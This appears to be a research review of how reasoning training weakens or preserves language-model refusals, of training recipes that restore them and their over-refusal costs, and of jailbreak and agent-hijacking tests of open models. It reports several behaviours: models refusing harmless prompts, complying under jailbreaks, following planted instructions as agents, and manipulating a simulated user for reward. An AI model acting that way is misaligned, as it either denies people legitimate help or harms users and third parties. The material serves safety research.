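| Qwen2.5 7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
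| Qwen2.5 7B | Puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Here RLVR often gained at least as much as SFT, so its small losses can't be due to having learned little. This answers the main objection to Cho and colleagues' comparison, at least for forgetting in general.

Chen and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time to find the cause. Removing the drift penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instructions. An older, simpler reinforcement learning algorithm caused nearly as little forgetting. The remaining explanation is the source of the training text. In RLVR a model learns from its own current attempts, so training strengthens responses it already sometimes writes. In SFT it must imitate text it might never have written, which disrupts much of its other behavior.

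Further experiments with SFT support this. A model still forgot a good deal when it trained on correct responses that it had generated once, before training began, but it forgot little or nothing when it generated fresh responses at the start of each pass through the data. If the same holds for refusal, the drift penalty central to Cho and colleagues' theory is not what protects it.

It is less certain whether this holds for refusal. Two of the other tasks measured safety on collections of harmful prompts, but Chen and colleagues report only the average over all the tasks. The average loss could be near zero even if safety fell, provided the model improved at mathematics. The SFT examples were also ordinary responses from a chat model, not the long chains of thought that s1.1 was trained on.

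The size of the contrast also depends on the training settings. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting during SFT, but the models also learned less. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) is subtitled "SFT Forgets Far Less than You Think", so researchers still disagree about how much forgetting SFT must cause.

In a simulation that used simple bell curves in place of a language model, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also begins to cause forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does. A short run on school mathematics stays close to what a chat model can do, but thousands of steps that turn a model into a different kind of reasoner may move it further away.

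### Evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken refusal

Cisco's post on R1, which Cho and colleagues cite as earlier evidence that reinforcement learning erodes safeguards, is poor evidence for that because Cisco tested no start model. The comparisons of R1 with V3 don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. The two models that Yong and Bach list as trained by reinforcement learning alone also don't isolate it, because one of the listed start models is wrong and the other is unclear.

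*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models with models made by SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation. Under neutral instructions, average toxicity scores were 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% for the reinforcement learning models and 41.9% for the SFT models. When judging stereotyped statements, the reinforcement learning models gave stereotyped responses 14.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the chat models and 4.5% for the SFT models.

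These results show that the two methods can do different kinds of damage, but they provide little evidence about refusal, because Kini and colleagues tested only the distilled models on harmful requests. The label "reinforcement learning" is also imprecise, because one model in that group, DeepScaleR, started from the distilled R1 Qwen 1.5B rather than the Qwen chat model used as its baseline. Its results therefore combine the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning.

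Olmo 3 offers a cleaner comparison because its developers published a version from each training stage. Latif and colleagues found that preference training raised the unsafe rate of both the chat model and the reasoning model, and that the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The finished reasoning model was slightly safer on SORRY-Bench than it had been after fine-tuning, but slightly less safe on AILuminate, where its unsafe rate was 15.3%, up from 13.8%. A full-scale run of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to destroy refusal, though Olmo's training covered more than mathematics.

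The behaviour a reward favours seems to matter at least as much as the training method. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a language model played the user and gave the rewards, so the model being trained could score well by manipulating the simulated user. Earlier safety training sometimes reduced the resulting harmful behaviour and sometimes increased it, depending on the design of the task. A program that checks answers is harder to manipulate than a simulated user, but it can still reward behaviour that is dangerous in other settings.

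The clearest example is *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen and Llama chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless factual questions using a search engine. The models already had full refusal training. The new training was RLVR, in which a program rewarded correct answers and the right format.

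On plain harmful requests, the trained models refused as strongly as their start models, with average refusal scores within a point of each other. Taken alone, this result agrees with Cho and colleagues. The trained models usually turned the request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of a crime, as they had learned to do in chat training. However, the Llama model sent some harmful searches without being prompted to.

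Yang and colleagues then used a simple trigger that made the models search before they had a chance to refuse. It made both kinds of model less safe, but affected the trained ones much more. Their searches scored up to 69.6% lower on safety than those of their start models, and they often sent several harmful searches in a row. Refusal fell by up to 23.8%, and the safety of the final answer by up to 31.8%. The pattern appeared in both model families, at all four sizes and with two reinforcement learning algorithms. Group relative policy optimization, the algorithm used for R1, reduced safety more than the other algorithm did.

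During training, search safety under the trigger fell as accuracy on ordinary questions rose. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which strengthens the habit of searching for close matches to the question because such searches are the best way to find the answer. When the request is harmful, the closest match is a harmful search. In the terms of Cho and colleagues' theory, the model succeeded on the training questions by responding in a way that is unsafe on other prompts. Training on mathematics may not strengthen any such habit, which would explain why RLVR on mathematics has done so little harm in short runs.

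## Restoring refusal and what it costs

A developer can try to restore a reasoning model's refusals with further training, whatever weakened them. If a thousand examples and an hour of computing are enough, no developer has to release an unsafe model because of a small budget. But a successful repair doesn't show why refusal was weak, because the same examples could bring back behavior the model had lost or teach it to refuse for the first time. Repairs that only change how the model begins its response are better evidence about the cause, because they involve no training and so can rely only on what the model has already learned.

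A repair can have two costs. The model may get worse at reasoning, or it may start to refuse harmless requests.

### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the loss of reasoning ability the "safety tax" and measured it in a two-stage pipeline. The first stage turns a chat model into a reasoning model, and the second trains that reasoning model to refuse. For the first stage they used existing models, mainly s1.1-32B, which was built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For the second they fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

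They tried two kinds of refusal. In their own dataset, DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always the same short sentence, to the effect that the model should not answer. In a sample from SafeChain, another dataset, the chain of thought contains a long discussion of the request before the refusal. They then asked 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, and used the BeaverTails classifier to count harmful answers. GPQA in the table is a set of graduate-level science questions.

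| Stage | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| Then short refusals | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| Then reasoned refusals | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

Short refusals removed almost all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. Reasoned refusals lowered scores by only 7 points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers at nearly twice the chat model's rate. The 7-point average is also uncertain, because it combines drops of 3 contest problems out of 30, 14 science questions out of 198 and 21 mathematics problems out of 500. Taken separately, only the mathematics drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

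Short refusals had similar effects on two more reasoning models. The harmful rate fell from 50.7% to 6.3% in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B and from 29.5% to 1.2% in LIMO-32B, and each model lost about 15 points on GPQA. Reasoned refusals were much less effective. They lowered the distilled model's harmful rate only to 42.1% and left LIMO's roughly unchanged at 30.5%, while LIMO lost eight points on GPQA. Huang and colleagues conclude that either kind of data restores safety, but reasoned refusals did so in s1.1 and hardly at all in the other two models.

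They also list Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting model for all three, but DeepSeek started its distilled model from the base version. The distilled model's 50.7% is therefore not an increase from the Instruct model's 16.7%.

The training itself took 10 minutes on eight GPUs with short refusals and 15 minutes with reasoned ones. At $2 per GPU hour, the longer run would cost about $4.

### Why short refusals hurt reasoning

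*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of response style by training two copies of the distilled Qwen 7B on the same 40,000 instructions, one with direct answers from GPT-3.5 and the other with reasoned answers from the distilled 70B model. Direct answers cut the model's ASR on StrongREJECT from 63.6% to 4.8%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. Reasoned answers left the programming score unchanged but cut the ASR only to 46.6%.

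One likely reason is that a model trained on short refusals learns to reason less on every task. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFEPATH* that a model trained on DirectRefusal spent much less time on reasoning problems.

Safety training may also make the model refuse harmless problems. Jeung and colleagues trained the distilled Llama 8B to begin its reasoning about harmful requests by calling them harmful. Its MATH500 score fell from 90.4% to 47.6%, and in a printed example it refuses to solve a currency conversion problem. With a milder opening about considering safety, the score was 84.0%. Some of the safety tax measured on mathematics problems is therefore over-refusal.

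The strength of the training also matters. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as STAR-1's, with the same number of examples and epochs. STAR-1's 32B model lost no reasoning ability on average. The higher learning rate may explain much of the collapse after training on short refusals.

### Five recipes

To build SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues drew 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless. The distilled 70B model answered each one five times. They kept an instruction only if Llama Guard classified all five responses as safe, and then picked one response at random. This filter removes most of the requests that the 70B model often answers unsafely, which may be why SafeChain improves safety so little. A request that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of being kept ($0.5^5 \approx 0.03$).

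Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, selected data by quality instead. They collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1 answered each one using the written policy for its category. GPT-4o then scored the responses on safety, relevance to the policy and quality of reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the team selected a varied set of 1,000 from these.

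Selecting examples this way improved safety far more than adding more of them. On the distilled Qwen 7B, 1,000 random SafeChain examples raised the average safety rate over four benchmarks from 45.4% to 67.1%, and all 40,000 raised it to 70.6%. The 1,000 STAR-1 examples raised it to 93.3%. R1 wrote the STAR-1 examples, so a model that complies with many harmful requests can evidently reason well about refusing them when given the rules.

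SafePath, the method of Jeung and colleagues, trains on even less text. For harmful prompts, it trains the model only to begin its chain of thought with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first", not on the reasoning that follows. The training data for the 8B model also included ordinary mathematics examples. Eight harmful prompts were enough for most of the safety gain.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have the model write its own refusals. They tell the model in an added instruction that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect its reasoning and answer. They discard whatever Llama Guard flags and train the model on the rest without the added instruction. For harmless prompts, they use the model's ordinary responses.

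Their argument for this concerns how far training must move the model. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$, and let $\alpha$ be the total probability of the responses that pass the safety filter. Dropping the others and rescaling gives $p^+(y) = p(y)/\alpha$. For any distribution $r$ of safe training responses,

$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

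The first term is the same for every choice of $r$, and the second is zero only if $r = p^+$. The model's own filtered responses therefore require the smallest change. Suppose a model complies 90% of the time, refuses briefly 8% of the time and refuses at length 2% of the time. Training on its own mix of refusals has a divergence of $-\log 0.1 = 2.3$. Training on responses from a teacher that always refuses at length has a divergence of $-\log 0.02 = 3.9$.

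The added instruction changes the mix of refusals, so ThinkSafe only approximates this minimum. The theorem also covers only the training prompts and, like Cho and colleagues' theorem about RLVR, doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its mathematical ability. The experiments suggest that including reasoning in the refusals helps. When Lee and colleagues removed it from the refusals but kept it in the harmless examples, Qwen3-4B's average reasoning score fell from 77.2% to 57.8%.

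*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning after a warm-up on 100 STAR-1 prompts. The model earns rewards for recognizing the danger as it reasons, keeping harmful content out of its reasoning and answer, giving an answer that matches its reasoning, and offering safe and useful advice. GPT-4o assigns these rewards using written guidance for each prompt, although the paper calls them verifiable. People agreed with GPT-4o's grades 90% to 94% of the time.

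The training also includes mathematics and code, and it adjusts each safety update so that it doesn't work against them. Let $g_s$ be the direction in which the safety objective would move the weights, and $g_r$ the direction for reasoning. If the two conflict, so that $\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$ is negative, Sun and colleagues use

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r \rangle}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

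In an example with only two weights, a safety direction of (−2, 3) and a reasoning direction of (1, 0) have a dot product of −2. The correction removes the part of the safety direction that would undo the reasoning, leaving (0, 3). The guarantee holds for very small steps and for the reasoning problems in the training data. The practical benefit is unproven. The 7B model scored 93.1% on MATH500 with the full method and 90.6% without the part that protects reasoning, but that gap could be due to chance.

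The table gives each paper's own results for the distilled Qwen 7B. The number of examples for SafePath comes from Lee and colleagues.

| Recipe | Training examples | Training cost | StrongREJECT ASR | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 4 GPUs, time not given | 63.6% → 46.6% | 83.4% → 83.6% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 45 minutes on 8 GPUs (8B model) | 63.9% → 1.0% | 86.2% → 87.4% |
| SafePath | 400 | 4 minutes | 49.2% → 10.4% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
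| ThinkSafe | Up to 40,000 | 3 hours on 2 GPUs (0.6B model) | 63.6% → 41.9% | 90.2% → 91.9% |
| SAVeR² | 100, then 2,000 | Up to 160 steps on 8 GPUs | 47.9% → 1.0% | 92.8% → 93.1% |

The starting scores differ even though the model is the same, so only the changes can be compared across rows. None of the recipes lowered the MATH500 score by more than half a point. On harder tests, this model solved two fewer of 30 contest problems after STAR-1 training and scored about five points lower on both GPQA and a programming test, though each of these drops could be due to chance.

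Jeung and colleagues report that SafePath trained this model 124 times as fast as DirectRefusal, which took them more than eight hours. Huang and colleagues used DirectRefusal to train a model over four times the size in 10 minutes, so most of SafePath's speed advantage probably comes from the training set-up.

Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the full R1, using 15,000 prompts and 1,024 AI chips. R1's score rose from 38.0% to 73.0% on a benchmark that checks whether the reasoning identifies the risk. The share of its final answers that were safe on the same benchmark was already 94.6% and rose to 98.8%. This repair was expensive, but the results on the smaller models show that a developer without such resources can still restore most refusals.

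### Repairs without training

Jiang and colleagues forced the six distilled R1 models to leave their chain of thought empty. The attack success rate fell from 45–81% to 0.3–4.8% on StrongREJECT, and from 33–51% to 1–11% on WildJailbreak.

Part of this drop occurs because the judge has nothing to flag in an empty chain of thought. Across the R1 models, 22.4% of StrongREJECT responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. But 36.5% of the answers were unsafe, so most of the improvement must be real.

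Adding SafePath's phrase to the start of the reasoning, again with no training, cut the distilled Qwen 7B's StrongREJECT rate from 49.2% to 14.8% and lowered its average reasoning score only from 65.3% to 64.7%. Emptying the chain of thought brought the rate to zero but reduced the reasoning score to 47.3%. With a similar phrase at the end of the reasoning, the harmful rate was about 30 points higher than with the phrase at the start. This fits the earlier finding that the first sentence of the reasoning often determines whether the model refuses.

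Five of the six distilled models started from base models, so they didn't inherit these refusals from earlier chat training. They presumably learned them from DeepSeek's general examples, pre-training, or both. The models can refuse, but DeepSeek did not train them to do so reliably while reasoning. That is a narrower failure than having no safety training, and it makes it unlikely that the models had forgotten what is harmful. This may not apply to other model families, since Latif and colleagues found that switching off reasoning made little difference in Qwen3.

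ThinkSafe trains a model on refusals it generates itself. This cut the HarmBench ASR from 35.1% to 9.1% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 57.0% to 40.2% in the distilled Qwen 7B. Lee and colleagues warn that the method assumes some earlier safety training, and the distilled models had less of it. When they trained the distilled 7B model on refusals from Qwen3-8B instead, safety improved more but reasoning got worse.

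### A retest of the recipes

Lee and colleagues retrained models with the other recipes themselves and tested them with Llama Guard as the judge. The table gives their results for the distilled Qwen 7B, with over-refusal measured on XSTest.

| Recipe | HarmBench ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Over-refusal | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 63.6% | 53.2% | 1.2% | 90.2% |
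| DirectRefusal | 52.3% | 33.6% | 50.2% | 43.6% | 89.8% |
| SafeChain | 51.0% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 0.4% | 91.5% |
| STAR-1 | 53.0% | 47.9% | 48.8% | 2.4% | 90.6% |
| SafePath | 55.2% | 64.9% | 52.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 40.2% | 41.9% | 35.4% | 0.4% | 91.9% |

STAR-1 and SafePath look far weaker here than in their own papers, most likely because Lee and colleagues used LoRA, while Wang and colleagues had trained all of the model's weights. Light training probably left these recipes only partly applied. But the same procedure worked well for STAR-1 on the distilled Llama 8B, where the StrongREJECT rate fell from 54.0% to 3.5%. SafePath also improved when Lee and colleagues gave it as many prompts as ThinkSafe, although ThinkSafe remained ahead. The retest shows which recipe works best under light training, the setting ThinkSafe was designed for.

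The retest also weakens the claim that short refusals must ruin reasoning. In the distilled Llama 8B, DirectRefusal lowered the StrongREJECT rate to 0.6%, while its MATH500 score fell only from 87.4% to 85.0%. However, the model also refused half of the harmless prompts.

### The price in harmless requests

Heavier training produced much more over-refusal. In a February 2026 study of harmful aims spread across long texts, the share of harmless prompts refused by the distilled Qwen 7B rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and to 36.4% with STAR-1. Sun and colleagues got a similar figure for STAR-1, 30% on XSTest, compared with 3% for the untreated model. Lee and colleagues' 2.4% and 0.0% for the same two recipes therefore seem to reflect how little their versions had learned.

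Wang and colleagues found that two of their models answered an average of only 68.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts. They had GPT-4o write harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and added 915 of these, with answers, to the training data. The share answered rose to 78.1%, while the average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

Sun and colleagues rewarded their model for answering harmless requests that look risky. These are the rates for the 7B model with and without that step, averaged over three sets of harmless prompts and two sets of harmful ones.

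| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without the step | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with the step | 22.3% | 96.1% |

SAVeR² with the step beats STAR-1 on both counts, which is a real advance. But the safety scores in the paper's main comparison, including its 1.0% ASR on StrongREJECT, match the version that refuses nearly half of the harmless prompts. Even with the step, SAVeR² refuses almost five times as many harmless prompts as the untreated model. SafeChain refuses almost no harmless prompts, but it handles two in five harmful prompts unsafely.

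Xie and colleagues' ten-example repair of s1.1-7B also greatly increased over-refusal. None of the five recipes gave the distilled Qwen 7B both a very low ASR and low over-refusal.

### Attacks outside the training data

Several recipes take their training prompts from the same source as their tests. SafeChain, SafePath and ThinkSafe all take harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, and SafeChain and ThinkSafe also use it as a benchmark. HarmBench was one of the sources for STAR-1, so it isn't an independent test of that dataset. Tests with other attacks are more informative, and Jeung and colleagues ran five such tests on the distilled Qwen 7B.

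| Type of attack | Untreated | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates that people shared online | 79.0% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 8.3% |
| Prompts that a second model writes and revises | 66.3% | 63.8% | 66.3% | 27.5% |
| A published set of jailbreak prompts | 45.0% | 34.8% | 27.3% | 3.0% |
| Requests in other languages | 9.0% | 19.2% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Text planted at the start of the reasoning | 26.2% | 32.2% | 22.9% | 18.6% |

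DirectRefusal and SafeChain gave little protection, and both made the model more vulnerable to requests in other languages. SafePath still worked well against fixed templates, but less well against prompts that adapt to the model. It helped least against planted text, which replaces the safety phrase.

Sun and colleagues tested STAR-1 and SAVeR² on AdvBench. A search for effective text strings succeeded 16% of the time against STAR-1 and 4% against SAVeR². Prompts revised by a second model succeeded 16% and 2% of the time, respectively, and a tree search over such prompts succeeded 8% and 2% of the time. The training did not include these attacks, so most of the protection seems to generalize.

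The jailbreak results on StrongREJECT are weaker evidence. Before any repair, the 7B model had an attack success rate of 47.9% for direct requests, 51.4% for prompts revised by a second model and 50.2% for persuasive rewordings. Because the jailbreaks barely raised the success rate above that of direct requests, resisting them after the repair shows little more than resistance to direct requests.

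Most of these results also depend on one judge, Llama Guard. Jiang and colleagues chose it after comparing four judges with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. It matched the labels 88.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% for HarmBench's judge. Later papers by Wang, Lee and Sun and their respective colleagues used it too. Llama Guard also filtered the training data for SafeChain and ThinkSafe, so models trained on that data could learn to write harmful responses that it misses. To check this, Lee and colleagues filtered with a different classifier, WildGuard. The results hardly changed, but Llama Guard still did the final scoring.

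STAR-1 has the best independent support. Yong and Bach got a similar fall in ASR with 50 of its examples and GPT-5 as the judge. For SAVeR², people labelled a sample of responses and agreed with Llama Guard on 99% of them. The evidence for SafePath's large gains against jailbreaks comes from its own paper. ThinkSafe measured its gains with Llama Guard and tested no attacks beyond WildJailbreak.

All these benchmarks put the harmful aim in a single, fairly short request. In the February 2026 study, models repaired with SafePath or STAR-1 often missed a harmful aim spread across a long text, even though they refused more than a third of harmless prompts.

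## Government and independent tests of later open models

A thousand well-chosen examples can restore most of a small model's refusals, so cost alone would not have stopped the developers of later open models from improving on R1's refusals. Most of the evidence on whether they did comes from outside testers, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

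### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American ones were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. NIST describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the newer V3.1 was apparently no more secure.

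Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives ranges for jailbroken requests of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5% to 12% for the American ones. NIST's 94% for DeepSeek is just below the first range, perhaps because the two figures cover different sets of requests, but the gap between the DeepSeek and American models is about the same in both sources.

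NIST's announcement gives no separate figure for gpt-oss, the most interesting of the American models here because it is both open and a reasoning model. If 8% is a simple average over all four American models, the rate for gpt-oss was at most 32%, and it was that high only if the other three never complied. If Ticong's range covers every American model, the rate for gpt-oss was at most 12%. Under either assumption, the jailbreak failed on gpt-oss most of the time but nearly always worked on R1-0528, which agrees with gpt-oss's high place in the Huawei ranking. Open weights and a chain of thought therefore don't explain DeepSeek's 94% rate.

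The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had tested the same update of R1 and found an attack success rate of only 39.6%. It used different jailbreaks and reached DeepSeek's models partly through the company's own service, which has a filter. According to Ticong, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself. (She writes that it did this for every model, but that can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public.) Either difference could explain much of the gap between 39.6% and 94%.

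The announcement also does not say how often the models complied with the same requests without the jailbreak. The Beijing team's figure for plain requests to R1-0528 was 30.0%, so the jailbreak probably raised compliance considerably.

CAISI found another large gap when it tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered. This differs from complying with a harmful request because the user of a hijacked agent hasn't asked for anything harmful.

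### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing results on its safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

For the refusal test, CAISI wrote 30 requests related to cyberattacks, on topics such as planning attacks, sabotage and evading defences. Many cybersecurity tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders, so each request stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. CAISI sent the requests first without a jailbreak and then with one, using whichever of 30 publicly available jailbreaks was most effective on each model.

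It used language models to judge whether each response fully complied, and a rubric for each question to calculate a detail score, the share of relevant keywords that the response contained. A response that used four of ten listed terms would get a detail score of 40%. This score accounts for cases where a jailbroken model agrees to help but writes nothing useful, the same problem that led Souly and colleagues to build StrongREJECT.

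GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without the jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed. The jailbreak may have distracted the model from the question, or its suspicious wording may have led to shorter refusals, which would contain fewer keywords, but the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

CAISI's way of picking a jailbreak inflates the ASR much less than counting a success if any attempt works. Suppose a model complies with 10% of jailbroken requests, whichever jailbreak the tester uses, and every outcome is independent. If the tester tries all 30 jailbreaks on each request and counts any success, the ASR will be about 96%. If the tester instead picks the one jailbreak with the highest rate over the 30 requests, its rate will average about 22%. That is still about double the true rate, because the jailbreaks are equally good and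 the tester has picked the one that did best by chance. Choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and reporting its rate on another would remove this bias. CAISI did so in its hijacking test but doesn't mention doing so here. The bias makes a model look worse, so it can't explain GLM-5.2's good result.

However, with only 30 requests, a model that refused them all could still have a true compliance rate of up to 11%, by the Wilson interval.

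GLM-5.2 did worse on biology. It answered more sensitive questions than the American models and gave more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the results don't show how much the model's answers would help someone. The questions are private, and CAISI calls them "sensitive" rather than malicious, so a biologist might reasonably ask some of them.

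The most worrying result came from ten agent tasks in ExploitBench, which gives a model a version of a browser component with a known flaw and has it build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it or its safeguards stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. With only ten tasks, its true refusal rate could be as high as 28%, but the contrast with the 30 malicious requests is still striking.

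CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nothing in the request sounds malicious. This seems right, but answering such a request is a different kind of failure from answering one with a stated criminal purpose. Security researchers build these attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such requests would be less useful for defence. Mazeika and colleagues left requests of this kind out of HarmBench for the same reason.

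How much a missing refusal matters also depends on what the model can do. On the full ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones. With their external filters off, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 38.1% and GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%. NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST reports that K3's safeguards also allowed this kind of work and that the model fell well short of the best American models. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

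### Direct requests and attacks

GLM-5.2's steady refusals under public jailbreaks are unusual. FAR.AI, a research organization that tests safeguards, has published results for two other leading open models, and both had much larger gaps in refusals between direct and attacked requests.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but under three attacks it complied with 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of requests, and with at least 98% in every subject. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% under attack.

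The next table sets these results beside earlier ones. The requests, attacks and judges all differ, so only the broad pattern is meaningful.

| Model | Direct requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 30.0% (Marjanović and colleagues) | 100% (Cisco) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 30.0% (Beijing Academy) | 94% (NIST) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 0% (FAR.AI) | 98% to 100% (FAR.AI) |
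| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Low, for malicious cyber requests (CAISI) | Low, for the same requests (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | 0.3% (FAR.AI) | Up to 99.4% (FAR.AI) |

R1 complied with nearly a third of plain harmful requests, while the 2026 models comply with almost none of the most serious ones. These newer models are also trained to reason, so reasoning training doesn't have to leave a model willing to comply with harmful requests. Part of the improvement may be because FAR.AI's requests were about more serious harms than many of the earlier ones, and developers presumably train models hardest to refuse those.

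The right-hand column has hardly changed for two of the three 2026 models. This is little evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because FAR.AI didn't test the start model for either one, and strong attacks also work on ordinary chat models. GLM-5.2's better result may be due to better training or weaker attacks. Weaker attacks probably don't explain the whole difference, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it tested.

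Rates near 0% and 100% can't rank models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would look perfectly safe on a direct-request test and no better than R1 under a strong attack. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four closed models. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred, so keeping the weights private apparently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. The testers found no jailbreak that worked across requests for less than an estimated $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak.

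Another option is to count how often a single attempt succeeds. The security company Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from private benchmarks and public competitions. In a November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of current models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. About three quarters of the participants never broke any model.

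These rates are much lower than FAR.AI's, but they measure something different. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who made 240 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Many of the attempts also came from people with little skill, whereas FAR.AI reported only attacks that it had found to work.

In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reports that open models did worst in a tracker that seems to be Gray Swan's. The competition result fits that ranking, though one model at the bottom of a list is weak evidence about open models in general.

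### Harmful requests to agents

In December 2026, Arena, a company known for having users vote on anonymous models' responses, released a test of 15 open-weight models acting as agents. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 harmful requests, including cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Each model attempted each request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether it had really helped.

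On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The lowest rate was 3.6%, for Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines, and the highest was 44.2%, for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate, 8.4%, but this was far above its 0.3% in FAR.AI's test of direct requests. Arena's requests were probably less obviously dangerous than FAR.AI's, and models may comply more readily when they have tools than when they can only answer.

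Repeated requests raised the rates, but less than one might expect. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five tries with 68.3% of the requests. If each try had an independent 44.2% chance, the figure would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.442)^5 \approx 0.95$$

The difference means the model reliably refuses some requests and usually complies with others. It did not comply with about a third of the requests in any of five attempts.

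Runs that began with the model using a tool ended in compliance 26.9% of the time, against 2.1% for runs that began with text. This resembles the finding that the first sentence of a chain of thought often determines whether a model refuses. But this is only a correlation. Refusing doesn't require a tool, so the first move may indicate the outcome without causing it.

凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases the model used a tool before finally refusing. A judge who read only the final message would miss the tool use, much as a judge who reads only R1's answer misses harmful material in its reasoning. The tool use may have been harmless, such as listing files, and the figure doesn't show how often it was.

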